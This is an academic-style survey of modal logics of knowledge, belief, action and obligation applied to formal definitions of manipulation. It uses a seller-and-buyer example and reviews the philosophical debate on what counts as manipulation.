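# Formal logics for reasoning about manipulation between agents

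## The logical tools: knowledge, belief, action and obligation

Formal logics of manipulation are modal logics that describe how one agent steers another agent's actions and hides the steering. Modal logic takes propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if", and adds operators such as "agent i knows that", "agent i brings it about that" and "it is obligatory that". These operators are much older than their use in modeling manipulation. The philosopher G. H. von Wright started the modern study of the logics of knowledge and obligation in 1951, while Leturc and Bonnet found no earlier formal logic of manipulation when they wrote *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* (2020).

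The test case is a sale on a shopping website. A seller tells a customer to trust the seller on quality, says there is no better product anywhere, and adds that the customer is free to check. The customer buys. The words "free to" matter because social psychologists have found that reminding people of their freedom can push them towards the choice the speaker wants. We can also suppose that the product has a fault and the seller knows it.

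Calling this manipulation involves several claims. The buyer believes something false. The seller intentionally brought about that belief and, through it, the purchase, and kept the buyer from noticing. Perhaps the seller was also not allowed to do this. A logic of manipulation needs a formula for each of these claims and a way to nest them, because hiding something from the buyer means that the buyer does not know something about what the seller is doing. The logic should also help settle questions where intuition is unclear, such as whether the seller also brought about the emptying of the buyer's bank account if the purchase empties it, and whether anyone can manipulate a target who sees exactly what is going on.

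Below, i is the seller (the manipulator) and j is the buyer (the target).

### Possible worlds

The usual treatment of knowledge goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Each way things could be is a possible world, and an agent knows p when p is true in every possible world that the agent's information leaves open.

A possible-worlds model, or Kripke model, as van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, define it, consists of a non-empty set of worlds, a relation R_i for each agent, and a valuation that fixes which basic propositions are true in which world. Write R_i(w) for the set of worlds that agent i considers possible when in world w. Truth is always truth at a world:

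- a basic proposition p is true at w if the valuation makes it true there;
- "not" and "and" work at each world just as in ordinary logic;
- K_i p ("i knows that p") is true at w if p is true at every world in R_i(w).

Belief is defined in the same way as knowledge, but with its own relation, S_i. The formula B_i p is true at world w if p is true at every world in S_i(w).

Let p be "the product has a fault". The example needs only two worlds, w and v, with p true in w and false in v. The actual world is w. The seller has inspected the product and can tell the worlds apart, so R_i(w) = {w} and R_i(v) = {v}. The buyer cannot, so R_j(w) and R_j(v) are both {w, v}.

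- K_i p is true at w. The only world in R_i(w) is w itself, and p is true there.
- K_j p is false at w, because R_j(w) contains v, where p is false. It is false at v for the same reason, so ¬K_j p is true at both worlds.
- K_i ¬K_j p, "the seller knows that the buyer does not know of the fault", is true at w, since ¬K_j p is true at the one world in R_i(w).
- K_j (K_i p ∨ K_i ¬p), "the buyer knows that the seller knows whether there is a fault", is also true at w. At w the seller knows p and at v the seller knows ¬p, so the disjunction holds at both worlds the buyer considers possible.

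That last formula is much of the reason the buyer listens to the seller. To add the effect of the sales talk, let S_j(w) and S_j(v) both be {v}, so that the buyer believes there is no fault. Then B_j ¬p and K_i B_j ¬p are both true at w, although p is true there. The seller knows of the fault and knows that the buyer believes there is none. The model does not show that the seller's talk produced this belief, and expressing that requires an operator for action.

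Models also soon need more than two worlds. If the buyer wonders whether the seller ever inspected the product, the model needs further worlds where the facts about the product are the same but the seller's information is different. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give a similar example, in which Bob is late for an interview with Alice and has left a message with a friend of hers, but cannot tell whether it reached her. The friend has not passed it on, but the model still needs a second world in which Bob is just as late and Alice knows it. Concealment always concerns what one agent knows about another, so models of manipulation tend to have several worlds that differ only in what the agents know.

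### Axioms for knowledge and belief

Nothing so far prevents an agent from "knowing" falsehoods. Each of the usual principles about knowledge and belief corresponds to a condition on the agent's relation. In the table, one world "reaches" another if the agent, in the first world, considers the second possible.

| Principle | Formula | Condition on the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution (K) | K_i(p → q) → (K_i p → K_i q) | none |
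| Truth (T) | K_i p → p | every world reaches itself |
| Consistency (D) | B_i p → ¬B_i ¬p | every world reaches at least one world |
| Positive introspection (4) | K_i p → K_i K_i p | if w reaches u and u reaches v, then w reaches v |
| Negative introspection (5) | ¬K_i p → K_i ¬K_i p | if w reaches u and v, then u reaches v |

The introspection principles, 4 and 5, apply to belief in the same form as to knowledge. Many logicians model knowledge with the system S5, which has the principles K, T, 4 and 5, and belief with KD45, which has K, D, 4 and 5. The most important difference is that KD45 lacks the truth axiom, T, so an agent can believe something false.

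The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) reports Timothy Williamson's case against positive introspection, which rests on the inexactness of observation, and Hintikka's rejection of negative introspection for knowledge. Negative introspection is the greater problem for reasoning about manipulation. Combined with the principles that people believe what they know and that their beliefs are consistent, it implies that nobody can wrongly believe that they know something, a result the encyclopedia credits to Voorbraak. Suppose the buyer believes that they know the product is sound, but does not know it. By negative introspection, the buyer knows that they do not know it, and therefore also believes that they do not know it. The consistency axiom forbids holding both beliefs.

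But a well-deceived buyer wrongly believes that they know something. The two-world model can allow this if we delete the arrow from v to w, so that R_j(w) is still {w, v} but R_j(v) is just {v}. Now K_j ¬p is true at v, so B_j K_j ¬p is true at w, and the buyer is confidently mistaken. Negative introspection fails at w, as it must. Leturc and Bonnet take roughly this approach. Their knowledge operator obeys S4.2, a weaker system that keeps truth and positive introspection but drops negative introspection. In its place, S4.2 requires only that any two worlds reached from one world both reach some common world. The amended model meets that condition.

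### Operators that hold of too much

Logicians call an operator normal if it obeys the distribution principle and holds of every logical truth. Any operator interpreted by a relation between worlds is normal, whatever it is meant to express. For example, "There is a fault or there is no fault" is true at every world, so it is true at every world in R_i(w), whichever worlds those are.

Normal knowledge operators make agents logically omniscient, meaning that they know all logical truths and everything that follows from what they know. This is usually excused as an idealisation, but it prevents the operators from representing manipulation that exploits the limits of the target's reasoning. For example, a seller might disclose every clause of a contract and count on the buyer not to work out what the clauses together imply. In a possible-worlds model, a buyer who knows the clauses also knows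 what they imply, so the seller's plan could not work.

Logics of action and intention run into problems even when the agents reason perfectly. If "the seller intends that" is a normal operator, the seller intends that the buyer either buys or does not buy. Side effects are another problem. Leturc and Bonnet describe a driver who deliberately crashes a car for the insurance money, and someone on the road dies. If "deliberately brings about" covers everything that holds in all the worlds the act leaves open and would not have held anyway, then the driver deliberately brought about the death. Leturc and Bonnet deny this, which seems right even if the driver is to blame for the death.

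Ability raises a different difficulty, because "an agent can force" is not a normal operator. A normal operator that holds of p and of q must also hold of "p and q". *Neighborhood Semantics for Modal Logic* (Pacuit, 2007) gives a small game in which this fails. Ann moves left or right, and then Bob picks one of two outcomes. If Ann goes left, p is true at both of Bob's options; if she goes right, q is true at both. So Ann can force p and can force q, but she cannot force both together, because on either side Bob has an option where one of them fails.

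### Neighbourhood semantics

Dana Scott and Richard Montague independently found a semantics without these commitments. It replaces the relation with a collection N(w) of sets of worlds, called neighbourhoods, for each world w. If □ stands for any operator of this kind, □p is true at w exactly when the set of worlds where p is true is in N(w).

This model is adapted from one of Pacuit's. Let p be "the buyer trusts the seller" and q be "the buyer buys", and let □ mean "the seller intends that". The model has three worlds: at w, the buyer trusts the seller but has not bought; at s, the buyer trusts the seller and buys; at v, the buyer buys without trusting the seller. Let N(w) contain only the set {s}.

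"p and q" is true only at s, so its set is {s}. This set is on the list, so □(p ∧ q) is true at w. The set for p is {w, s}, which is not on the list, so □p is false at w. The seller therefore intends a trusting purchase without having trust as a separate aim. The set for "q or not q" is {w, s, v}, which is not on the list either, so the seller does not intend a tautology.

No relation could produce this pattern. □p is false at w only if the relation leads from w to a world where p is false, and v is the only such world. But p ∧ q is also false at v, so □(p ∧ q) would be false at w too.

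The principles that neighbourhood semantics gives up can be restored one at a time by placing conditions on the lists. If every list contains the intersection of any two of its sets, then □p and □q together imply □(p ∧ q). If every list contains all the supersets of its members, then □(p ∧ q) implies □p. If every list contains the set of all worlds, then □p holds whenever p is a logical truth. The three conditions together give the weakest normal logic again. They are not fully independent, because the set of all worlds is a superset of every set, so a non-empty list that contains all supersets of its members also contains it. Leturc and Bonnet want to say that nobody deliberately brings about a tautology, so they cannot let a deliberate effect split into its conjuncts.

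In every neighbourhood model, □φ and □ψ have the same truth value whenever φ and ψ are logically equivalent, because φ and ψ are true at the same worlds. A neighbourhood operator therefore still cannot represent an agent who intends something under one description but not under a logically equivalent one.

Action logics differ on whether an agent brings about every consequence of an act. STIT logic, which formalises "agent i sees to it that p", treats a choice as a set of possible histories, and the agent ensures whatever holds in all of them, including side effects. BIAT logic, which formalises "agent i brings it about that p", is a family of weaker systems, usually with neighbourhood semantics, in which an agent need not bring about every consequence.

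### Obligation

The operator O stands for "it is obligatory that". We can use it to define permission (P p) as ¬O ¬p and prohibition (F p) as O ¬p. In standard deontic logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents it, O p is true at w if p is true at every world that is acceptable from the standpoint of w. Every world has at least one acceptable world, so p and ¬p are never both obligatory. Because people break rules, a world need not be acceptable from its own standpoint, so O p does not imply p. This O is a normal operator, so it makes every logical truth obligatory, which is odd, but most deontic logicians accept it for convenience. The logic's serious paradoxes concern other questions, such as what one ought to do after breaking a rule.

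O becomes useful for manipulation once it combines with an operator for action. Write E_i for "i brings it about that", and let q again be "the buyer buys". Then O ¬E_i q means that the seller must not get the buyer to buy. O E_i ¬q is a far heavier duty, to see to it that the buyer does not buy, whoever else may be selling. And ¬O E_i q means only that the seller has no duty to make the sale. A ban on hidden influence takes more nesting:

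O ¬E_i ¬K_j E_i q

Expressing the rule "the seller must not bring it about that the buyer does not know that the seller is bringing about the purchase" requires obligation, action and knowledge in the same language. Such combinations are still uncommon. Cignarale (2026) writes in *From Actions to Obligations* that systematic interaction between logics of knowledge and logics of obligation is limited, and offers a new logic that joins them.

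### What one can ask of a logic

A formula is satisfiable if it is true at some world of some model that meets the logic's conditions, and valid if it is true at every world of every such model. Given the truth axiom, the seller and the buyer cannot know opposite things, so K_i p ∧ K_j ¬p is not satisfiable. They can believe opposite things, as they do in the sale, so B_i p ∧ B_j ¬p is satisfiable. A proposed definition of manipulation should at least be satisfiable, since otherwise it would make manipulation impossible. In standard STIT logics, the most obvious formula for "i ensures that j freely acts" is unsatisfiable.

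A valid formula is true in every model, and there are infinitely many models, so nobody can check validity by going through them. Logicians instead use a proof system, which is a list of axioms with rules for deriving further formulas. The system is sound if it proves only valid formulas and complete if it proves all of them. In a sound system, a derivation of "if i manipulates j, then r" establishes r for every case of manipulation the models can describe. If the system is complete and no such derivation exists, then i manipulates j and r is false in some model. Leturc and Bonnet prove both properties for their logic, and Cignarale does so for his.

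Model checking is a more modest task, which is to determine whether a given formula is true in a given model. The computations on the two-world model were model checking done by hand, and software can do the same for large finite models. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues mention a railway crossing, where the property to verify is that the train is never on the crossing while the gate is up. For the sale, one would write down the worlds, the relations and the lists, and check whether "the seller manipulates the buyer" is true at w. The answer's reliability depends on the model's accuracy, and someone still has to decide what the buyer could rule out.

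## What counts as manipulation

Checking whether "the seller manipulates the buyer" is true in a model requires a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have not settled on one. Most distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but they disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, sorts most accounts into three groups, which describe manipulation as getting around the target's reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

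A formal definition needs more specific conditions. The main candidates are that the manipulator changes what the target does, changes what the target believes, intends the effect, conceals it, relies on a falsehood, harms the target, or bypasses the target's reason.

### Six test cases

- *The armed robber* points a gun at a passer-by and demands a wallet. Nearly everyone calls this coercion. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, adds that coercion typically depends on transparency, since the threat works only if the passer-by understands it. Writers disagree mainly about where coercion shades into manipulation. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg put both on one scale of force, which runs from outright compulsion down to simple requests.
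- *The subliminal advertisement* flashes "Drink Coke" too briefly for viewers to notice, and they buy the drink. Real subliminal advertising probably works far less well than this. If it did work, most writers would call it manipulation, although it fits badly with definitions that require a falsehood, because "Drink Coke" is neither true nor false.
- *Open guilt-tripping* is common in families. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, describes a mother who reminds her daughter how hard it was to raise her, in order to get her way on a trifling matter that is the daughter's own business. The daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing and gives in anyway. Most philosophers call this manipulation, but anyone who thinks manipulation must be hidden has to call it something else.
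- *Truthful but selective disclosure* is what a seller does who knows of a fault, tells the customer only true things, leaves out the fault and makes the sale. Most writers would call this manipulation or deception. They disagree about which it is, and about how much a seller may leave out.
- *Unintended influence* can come from a shop's software that tries out many page layouts and keeps the ones that sell most. One layout works by making customers anxious, though nobody at the shop chose it for that reason or foresaw the effect. This case has no standard verdict. Some writers deny that it is manipulation, some call it manipulation in a looser sense, and some call it manipulation because the designers took too little care.
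- *A friend's open request* for help with moving house gets a yes. Hardly anyone calls this manipulation. The exceptions use the word very broadly, as Franke and van Rooij (2015), in *Strategies of Persuasion, Manipulation and Propaganda*, do when they apply it to any purposeful influence on another agent, including influence that benefits the target.

The robber, the mother and the friend each intend to change what someone else does, and none of them hides this intention or needs to say anything false. So a definition that uses only action, intention, concealment and falsehood cannot count the mother as a manipulator without also counting the robber and the friend.

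### Action and belief

Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, treats manipulation as one of many ways of influencing behaviour. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes it as a means of getting people to do what they were not initially inclined to do. Leturc and Bonnet also require an effect on the target's actions. The usual objection is that people can manipulate feelings and attitudes without aiming at any particular act. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, cites films that critics call manipulative. Sunstein's book opens with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether it could change their emotions. The researchers measured the change by what users posted, but people were alarmed that a platform could make its users sadder or angrier at will. A logic that defines manipulation through action excludes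 such cases, which may be acceptable if its purpose is to reason about what agents do.

*Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues* (Brännström, Sakama and Nieves, 2025) lists three conditions for manipulation, which are belief change, concealment and intent. A well-known example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow tests the belief-change condition. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer. The officer believes him, takes him to the hospital and requests his admission. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him. He seems to have manipulated both of them, although the psychiatrist believes nothing false.

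She did learn that the officer had made the request. But almost any influence on a reasoning agent changes some belief, as the friend's open request does, so requiring a change of belief excludes very little. Requiring the belief to be false would exclude the psychiatrist's case.

### Falsehood

The political theorist Robert Goodin held that manipulation requires deception. In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), he proposed judging whether an interference is manipulative by asking whether it is deceptive and whether it goes against the target's putative will. Christian Coons and Michael Weber's collection *Manipulation: Theory and Practice* (2014) contains a similar formula, "a kind of deceptive non-coercive influence". Cohen's *Manipulation and Deception* (2017) quotes that formula and rejects it.

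Cohen's main example is a drug company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers wrongly come to believe that the pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. But the company has told them nothing false, since pills have to be some colour and a colour is neither true nor false. In another example, a shop charges three percent more for paying by card and advertises this as a discount for cash, expecting customers to conclude that it is cheaper than the shop next door, which has the same prices. Cohen holds that a deceiver must communicate a falsehood, if only by implication or gesture, and that this falsehood must directly cause the target's false belief. The company and the shop instead exploit flaws in their customers' judgement, so on this view they manipulate without deceiving.

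How much this example proves depends on how deception is defined. On the more common definition, an agent deceives by intentionally causing someone to believe something the agent thinks is false. The drug company does deceive its customers in this sense, so Goodin could accept the example and keep the condition.

Selective disclosure is a better counterexample, because it can work without any false belief. Franke and van Rooij give a decision table that fits the sale. A product is equally likely to be in any of six conditions, which would make it worth −1, 1, 3, 7, −1 or 1 to the customer, while an alternative is certain to be worth 2. The product is worth about 1.7 on average, so the customer should take the alternative. If the seller truthfully rules out the last two conditions, the average rises to 2.5 and the customer buys. If the product is in the first condition, the customer gets −1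 instead of 2, despite having only true beliefs and calculating correctly.

Many real cases involve a false belief. Sunstein's example is an airline ticket advertised for "just $199" that costs $299 after fees. He classes the advertisement as deception without lying. Cohen could agree, because the advertisement implies that $199 is the full price.

### Concealment

Goodin also held that manipulation happens invisibly. His argument, which Leturc and Bonnet quote, rests on how people use the word: when we tell people that someone is manipulating them, we think we are telling them something they do not know. Sapir Handelman, who has written a book on thought manipulation, similarly concludes that the target cannot identify the influence as manipulative while it is happening. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018), the best-known recent defence of this view, argues that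 manipulation is at its core hidden influence.

Goodin's view that manipulation is hidden influence fits many uses of the word, but not all. When someone protests "stop manipulating me", both sides may already know that the accusation is true. Barnhill points out that we are often "lucidly aware" that someone is making us feel guilty or embarrassed, even as we act on the feeling. Cohen adds flattery and seduction that the target sees through, and Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* also rejects the hidden-influence view because manipulation is sometimes overt.

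The philosopher Radim Bělohrad has tried to save the condition that manipulation must be hidden. He argues that manipulators hide their intentions, and that the test is whether they could state those intentions openly and still succeed. Cohen replies that placebos still help patients when doctors openly describe them as placebos. The example is not ideal, since many people would call that honest treatment. Cohen's stronger point is that a mother who merely announces that she could make her daughter feel guilty has not yet done so, and that the guilt-trip can work even if the daughter understands it completely.

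Bělohrad's other defence is to reclassify open manipulation as coercion. Cohen answers this convincingly with the example of drug companies that send attractive sales representatives to doctors. The doctors know exactly why the representatives have come and still prescribe more of the drug. If this were coercion, the doctors would not be to blame for their prescriptions. And since people usually have more control over an influence they notice, the same charm would have to be even more coercive when the doctors did not notice it.

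Anyone who keeps the condition must also decide whether the target has to be unaware of the influence itself, the way it works, or the purpose behind it. In another of Cohen's examples, Nicole asks her neighbour Isaac, who is recovering from a stroke, to build her a shelf. She needs one, but she asks because she wants to restore his sense of worth. Isaac knows that she is getting him to build a shelf, but not why. In the shopping example, the buyer likewise knows that the seller wants a sale. If the seller hides anything about the influence, it is how the words "you are free to check" affect the buyer.

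### Intention

Cohen holds that manipulation must be at least partly intentional, and reports knowing of nobody who claims otherwise. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's influential account as also requiring the manipulator to influence the target's attitudes intentionally. Philosophers disagree about how much the manipulator must intend. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to aim to get someone to do what one wants while being reckless about the means, even if one is unaware of having this aim. Kate Manne's example is Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and Manne regards this as manipulation even though Joan does not consciously intend it. Cohen accepts the example but thinks that Joan still intends to influence her relatives, though not under the description "manipulating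 them".

Leturc and Bonnet are stricter, because they hold that agents know what they deliberately do. Joan would not count as a manipulator on their view, and neither would the shop in the case of unintended influence.

Klenk defines manipulation by a kind of indifference instead of an intention to mislead. On his account, manipulators do not choose their method for its ability to reveal reasons to the target. He first called this carelessness, but writes in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word wrongly suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan carefully. The account can cover the shop's software, which selects layouts by sales alone. It also covers the guilt-tripping mother if she does not care whether her daughter has good reason to feel guilty.

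### Harm and the bypassing of reason

Few writers, if any, require that manipulation harm its target. Barnhill comes close by defining it as influence that makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically against their interests, or probably so in the present context. The word "typically" allows the definition to cover manipulation that benefits the target, as in Barnhill's own example of a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine.

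The idea that manipulation bypasses reason has wider appeal, but it is hard to state precisely. If it means that the target does not deliberate at all, it covers subliminal messages and hypnosis but leaves out guilt trips, nagging and most of what people ordinarily call manipulation. If it means any influence that does not work through the target's understanding, as Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's account of psychological manipulation implies, it is too broad, because flirting when asking someone on a date or dressing up for an interview would count. Massimo Renzo argued in 2025 that manipulators instead exploit the target's ability to respond to reasons and need that ability to be intact, which makes subliminal advertising hard to classify as manipulation.

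Two examples from Barnhill may explain the difference better. In one, a father makes his daughter feel so guilty about a holiday in Brazil that she cancels it. In the other, a father makes his daughter feel so guilty about embezzling money that she returns it. Barnhill counts only the first as manipulation. Both fathers use guilt openly, but only the daughter who embezzled has something to feel guilty about. This would separate the guilt-tripping mother from the friend who asks for help. It would also require a formal definition to represent which emotions are appropriate, and operators for knowledge, belief and action do not represent this.

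### Whether one definition is possible

Noggle's 2025 book defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, a definition meant to cover both trickery and pressure. In trickery, the mistake is a false belief or some other faulty state of mind. In pressure, it is acting against one's own better judgement. This definition fits the daughter who thinks she should stand firm but gives in. It may not fit another of Barnhill's examples, in which one parent does not want to go camping and the other calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the reluctant parent agrees rather than disappoint them. Once the children have cheered, agreeing may well be the right decision, so the parent may not have made a mistake. Barnhill treats this as manipulating a situation and sets it aside as a separate kind.

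In a book published the same year, Cohen concludes that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions. Cases resemble one another in features such as playing on psychological vulnerabilities or lacking transparency, and some have more of these features than others. For Cohen, the metaphor of operating a person like a machine unites them. Sunstein also doubts that a single definition will cover every case, and offers two. He thinks an approximate definition is enough for the legal right against manipulation that he proposes.

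If Cohen is right, every formal definition will misclassify some cases. A logician can still follow Sunstein's example and define one important kind of manipulation for a particular purpose.

### The logicians' working definition

Under Leturc and Bonnet's definition, one agent manipulates another if and only if the first deliberately uses the second as an instrument while making sure to conceal this from the second. The longer article *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems* keeps almost the same wording. The definition combines an effect on the target's action with intention and concealment, and it does not require falsehood, harm or the bypassing of reason. All three conditions can be written with operators for action and knowledge, which is a large part of its appeal. Brännström and colleagues offer an alternative set of conditions, and researchers who study AI systems have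 proposed causal definitions.

The working definition agrees with the usual view that the subliminal advertisement is manipulative and that the robber and the friend, who hide nothing, are not. It excludes unintended influence, but its most serious drawback is that it also excludes open guilt-tripping. Whether it covers truthful but selective disclosure depends on the details, because a seller can hide a fault without hiding the attempt to make a sale.

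## Making another agent act

A logic of manipulation must be able to express that a seller influences a buyer before it can express that the seller intends or hides that influence. It therefore needs a formula for one agent making another act. The obvious candidate puts one action operator inside another, as in "i sees to it that j sees to it that p". This formula is contradictory in STIT logic whenever j could have avoided the act, but BIAT logics allow it. The logics differ because they rest on different views of what makes something an agent's own act, and anyone defining influence has to take a position on that question.

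### Moments, histories and choices

STIT logic grew out of work that the philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff published in 1988. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, pictures time as a tree of moments that branches towards the open future but not towards the settled past. A history is one complete path through the tree. At each moment, an agent's choices divide the histories through that moment into separate groups. The agent selects one group, and the other agents and chance determine which history within it comes about. Some agents have only a single group containing every history, so they have no real choice. Belnap suggests that most of us may be in this position most of the time, and certainly are when asleep.

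A formula is true or false at a moment on a history, because several histories with different futures can run through the same moment. If time moves in discrete steps, the operators work as follows:

- □p ("it is settled that p") is true at moment m on history h if p is true at m on every history through m. ◇p ("it is possible that p") is short for ¬□¬p.
- [i stit]p is true at m on h if p is true at m on every history in the choice that i makes on h.
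- [i dstit]p is true at m on h if [i stit]p is true there and □p is false.
- Xp is true at m on h if p is true at the next moment on h.

Logicians call [i stit] the Chellas stit, after Brian Chellas, who published an early logic of "sees to it that" in 1969. In this sense every agent sees to it that two and two make four. The deliberative stit, [i dstit], excludes such cases by also requiring that p could have been false had the agents acted differently.

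Suppose the seller decides whether to praise a product at the same moment the buyer decides whether to buy it. If nothing is left to chance, there are four histories.

| | Buyer buys | Buyer declines |
|---|---|---|
| Seller praises the product | h1 | h2 |
| Seller keeps quiet | h3 | h4 |

The rows are the seller's choices and the columns are the buyer's. Let p be "the buyer buys". On h1 the buyer's choice is {h1, h3}. Since p is true on both of these histories but false on h2, [j dstit]p is true on h1. The seller does not see to it that p, because the seller's row also contains h2.

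In STIT models, independence of agents requires any combination of choices open to different agents at one moment to have at least one history in common. Belnap calls this the "Something Happens" condition. Another rule, "no choice between undivided histories", prevents agents from choosing at a given moment between undivided histories, which stay together until some later moment. Lorini (2013) explains in *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning* that an agent who will be able to choose between two histories later cannot choose between them now.

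### Why nobody can ensure another's free act

Take simultaneous choices first. Suppose that [i stit][j dstit]p is true at m on h, where i and j are different agents.

1. History h belongs to i's own choice, so [j dstit]p is true on h. By the negative condition, p is false on some history g through m.
2. History g belongs to one of the choices open to j. Call that choice D.
3. By independence, D and the choice that i makes on h have some history k in common.
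4. Because k is in i's choice, [j dstit]p is true on k. So p is true on every history in the choice that j makes on k, which is D.
5. But g is in D, and p is false on g.

The supposition is therefore contradictory, so ¬[i stit][j dstit]p is valid. In the table, the seller's praise for the product could ensure a deliberate purchase only if h2 did not exist, but independence guarantees that h2 exists.

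Replacing the deliberative operator with Chellas's does not help much. The formula [i stit][j stit]p is satisfiable, but it implies □p, so i can make j see to something only if it was going to happen anyway. In *Action theories*, Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018) call this principle "make do implies settled". They grant that it may seem unfortunate from a common-sense point of view, but note that it fits well with game theory. In *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007) proved that the principle is equivalent to the independence axiom for two agents.

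Independence itself is open to question. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard imagine two people in front of a door too narrow for both to go through at once. Either can go through if the other stands still. Independence is plausible for what the two people try to do, but much less plausible for what they succeed in doing.

Rejecting independence would still not make the formula work for manipulation, because a manipulator usually acts before the target responds. Let the seller speak at moment m and the buyer decide at the next moment. To test whether [i stit]X[j dstit]p can be true at m, suppose it is true there on some history h, and let n be the next moment on h.

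1. The tree never branches towards the past, so every history through n also passes through m. All these histories are undivided at m.
2. The choice that i makes on h contains h. Since i cannot choose between undivided histories, it contains every other history through n as well.
3. So [j dstit]p is true at n on every history through n, and therefore p is too. At n, it is settled that p.
4. But [j dstit]p is true at n on h only if p is not settled at n.

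Lorini and Sartor (2014) derive the same result from axioms in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*. In their proof, all the agents together ensure whatever i ensures, and whatever they together ensure about the next moment is settled once that moment arrives. So [i stit]X[j dstit]p implies X□([j stit]p ∧ ¬□p), which in turn implies X(□p ∧ ¬□p), a contradiction.

The proof for later choices does not use independence or require i and j to be different people, so it also shows that nobody can see to it today that they themselves will freely do something tomorrow. For example, a shopper who resolves tonight to resist a sale has not ensured that they will freely refuse. If they give their bank card to a friend and this makes the purchase impossible, not buying is settled and is no longer a deliberate act.

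A seller likewise cannot ensure that a buyer deliberately makes a purchase. If the buyer can still refuse after hearing the seller, the seller has not ensured the purchase, and if the buyer cannot refuse, the purchase is not the buyer's deliberate act. A seller who charges the buyer's card can make it true that the buyer "sees to" the payment in Chellas's sense, but only because in that sense everyone sees to whatever is settled.

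### Logics that allow it

BIAT logics have older roots. Belnap traces the analysis of action as "doing so that something is the case" to Anselm of Canterbury, around 1100. In 1957, Stig Kanger used "sees to it that" in a formula about obligation, and in the 1970s Ingmar Pörn developed a logic of "brings it about that". In BIAT logics, the formula E_i E_j p, read as "i brings it about that j brings it about that p", is consistent.

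The semantics that Dag Elgesem proposed in the 1990s shows how. For each agent i, world w and set of worlds X, a function f_i picks out the worlds in which i realises the ability that i has in w to bring about X. The formula E_i p is true at w if w is itself one of the worlds that f_i picks out for w and the set of worlds where p is true. The function obeys three conditions:

- f_i(w, X) is always part of X, so whatever an agent brings about is true.
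- Any world in both f_i(w, X) and f_i(w, Y) is also in f_i(w, X ∩ Y), so an agent who brings about p and brings about q brings about their conjunction.
- If X contains every world, f_i(w, X) is empty, so nobody brings about a logical truth.

Three worlds are enough to make the nested formula E_i E_j p true. In w, buyer j buys the product, in u someone else buys it, and in v it stays unsold. Let p be "the product is sold", which is true at w and u. Let f_j(w, {w, u}) = {w}, and let f_j be empty for all other arguments. Then E_j p is true only at w. If f_i(w, {w}) = {w}, then E_i E_j p is true at w, which means that seller i brings it about that buyer j brings about the sale.

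Whether the seller also brought about the sale depends in the model on whether w is in f_i(w, {w, u}), and the three conditions allow either answer. Chellas (1992), in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*, discusses the principle that E_i E_j p implies E_i p, a version of the legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts in person. The principle is valid in Chellas's own logic. Governatori and Rotolo (2005), in *On the Axiomatisation of Elgesem’s Logic of Agency and Ability*, report that Elgesem rejects it, and that Santos, Jones and Carmo adopt the opposite principle, that E_i E_j p implies ¬E_i p, because they reserve E for direct and personal action. Santos, Jones and Carmo add a second operator for indirect action, which does obey the maxim. Troquard has suggested a compromise in which i and j bring about p as a group.

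BIAT can also distinguish making someone act from making them try. Troquard's *A simple logic of tool manipulation* adds an operator A_j for "j tries to bring it about that", so that E_i A_j p can be true while p is false. For example, a seller might get a buyer to try to pay with a card that the bank then declines. In the same language, a tool t has a function if it brings it about that p holds whenever its user u tries to bring about p, and E_u E_t(A_u p → p) describes the user giving it that function. Leturc and Bonnet define manipulation as using a person as an instrument, and this formula applies the same nested form to actual instruments. But using a tool is a case of assistance, and the user and the tool need not bring about the result alone. *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (Troquard, 2025) builds a theory of group action from such relations of successful assistance, which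 suits cooperation better than manipulation.

### Whether an act must be avoidable

Both families require an act to make a difference, but they test for this in different ways. In STIT, another outcome must still be possible when the agent acts, with everything that has already happened held fixed, including any earlier influence. Pörn's counterfactual test requires that p might have been false if the agent had done the opposite of everything they actually did. Kanger's stricter version requires that p would have been false. Neither counterfactual test checks whether the agent could still have done otherwise.

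Elgesem requires even less. Governatori and Rotolo interpret the axiom that nobody brings about a logical truth as a requirement of avoidability, but the axiom excludes only results that hold in every possible world. Elgesem's account relies mainly on the idea, partly taken from Harry Frankfurt, that an agent acts by guiding their behaviour towards a goal. People can do this even when someone else has given them the goal.

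Suppose a hypnotist leaves someone able only to open a window. If the person had not moved, the window might have stayed shut, so the case can pass Pörn's test. In deliberative STIT, however, the person does not count as having opened the window, because by then no other outcome was possible. If the hypnotist instead leaves a slight possibility of resistance, the person does count as having acted, but the hypnotist has not ensured that they would.

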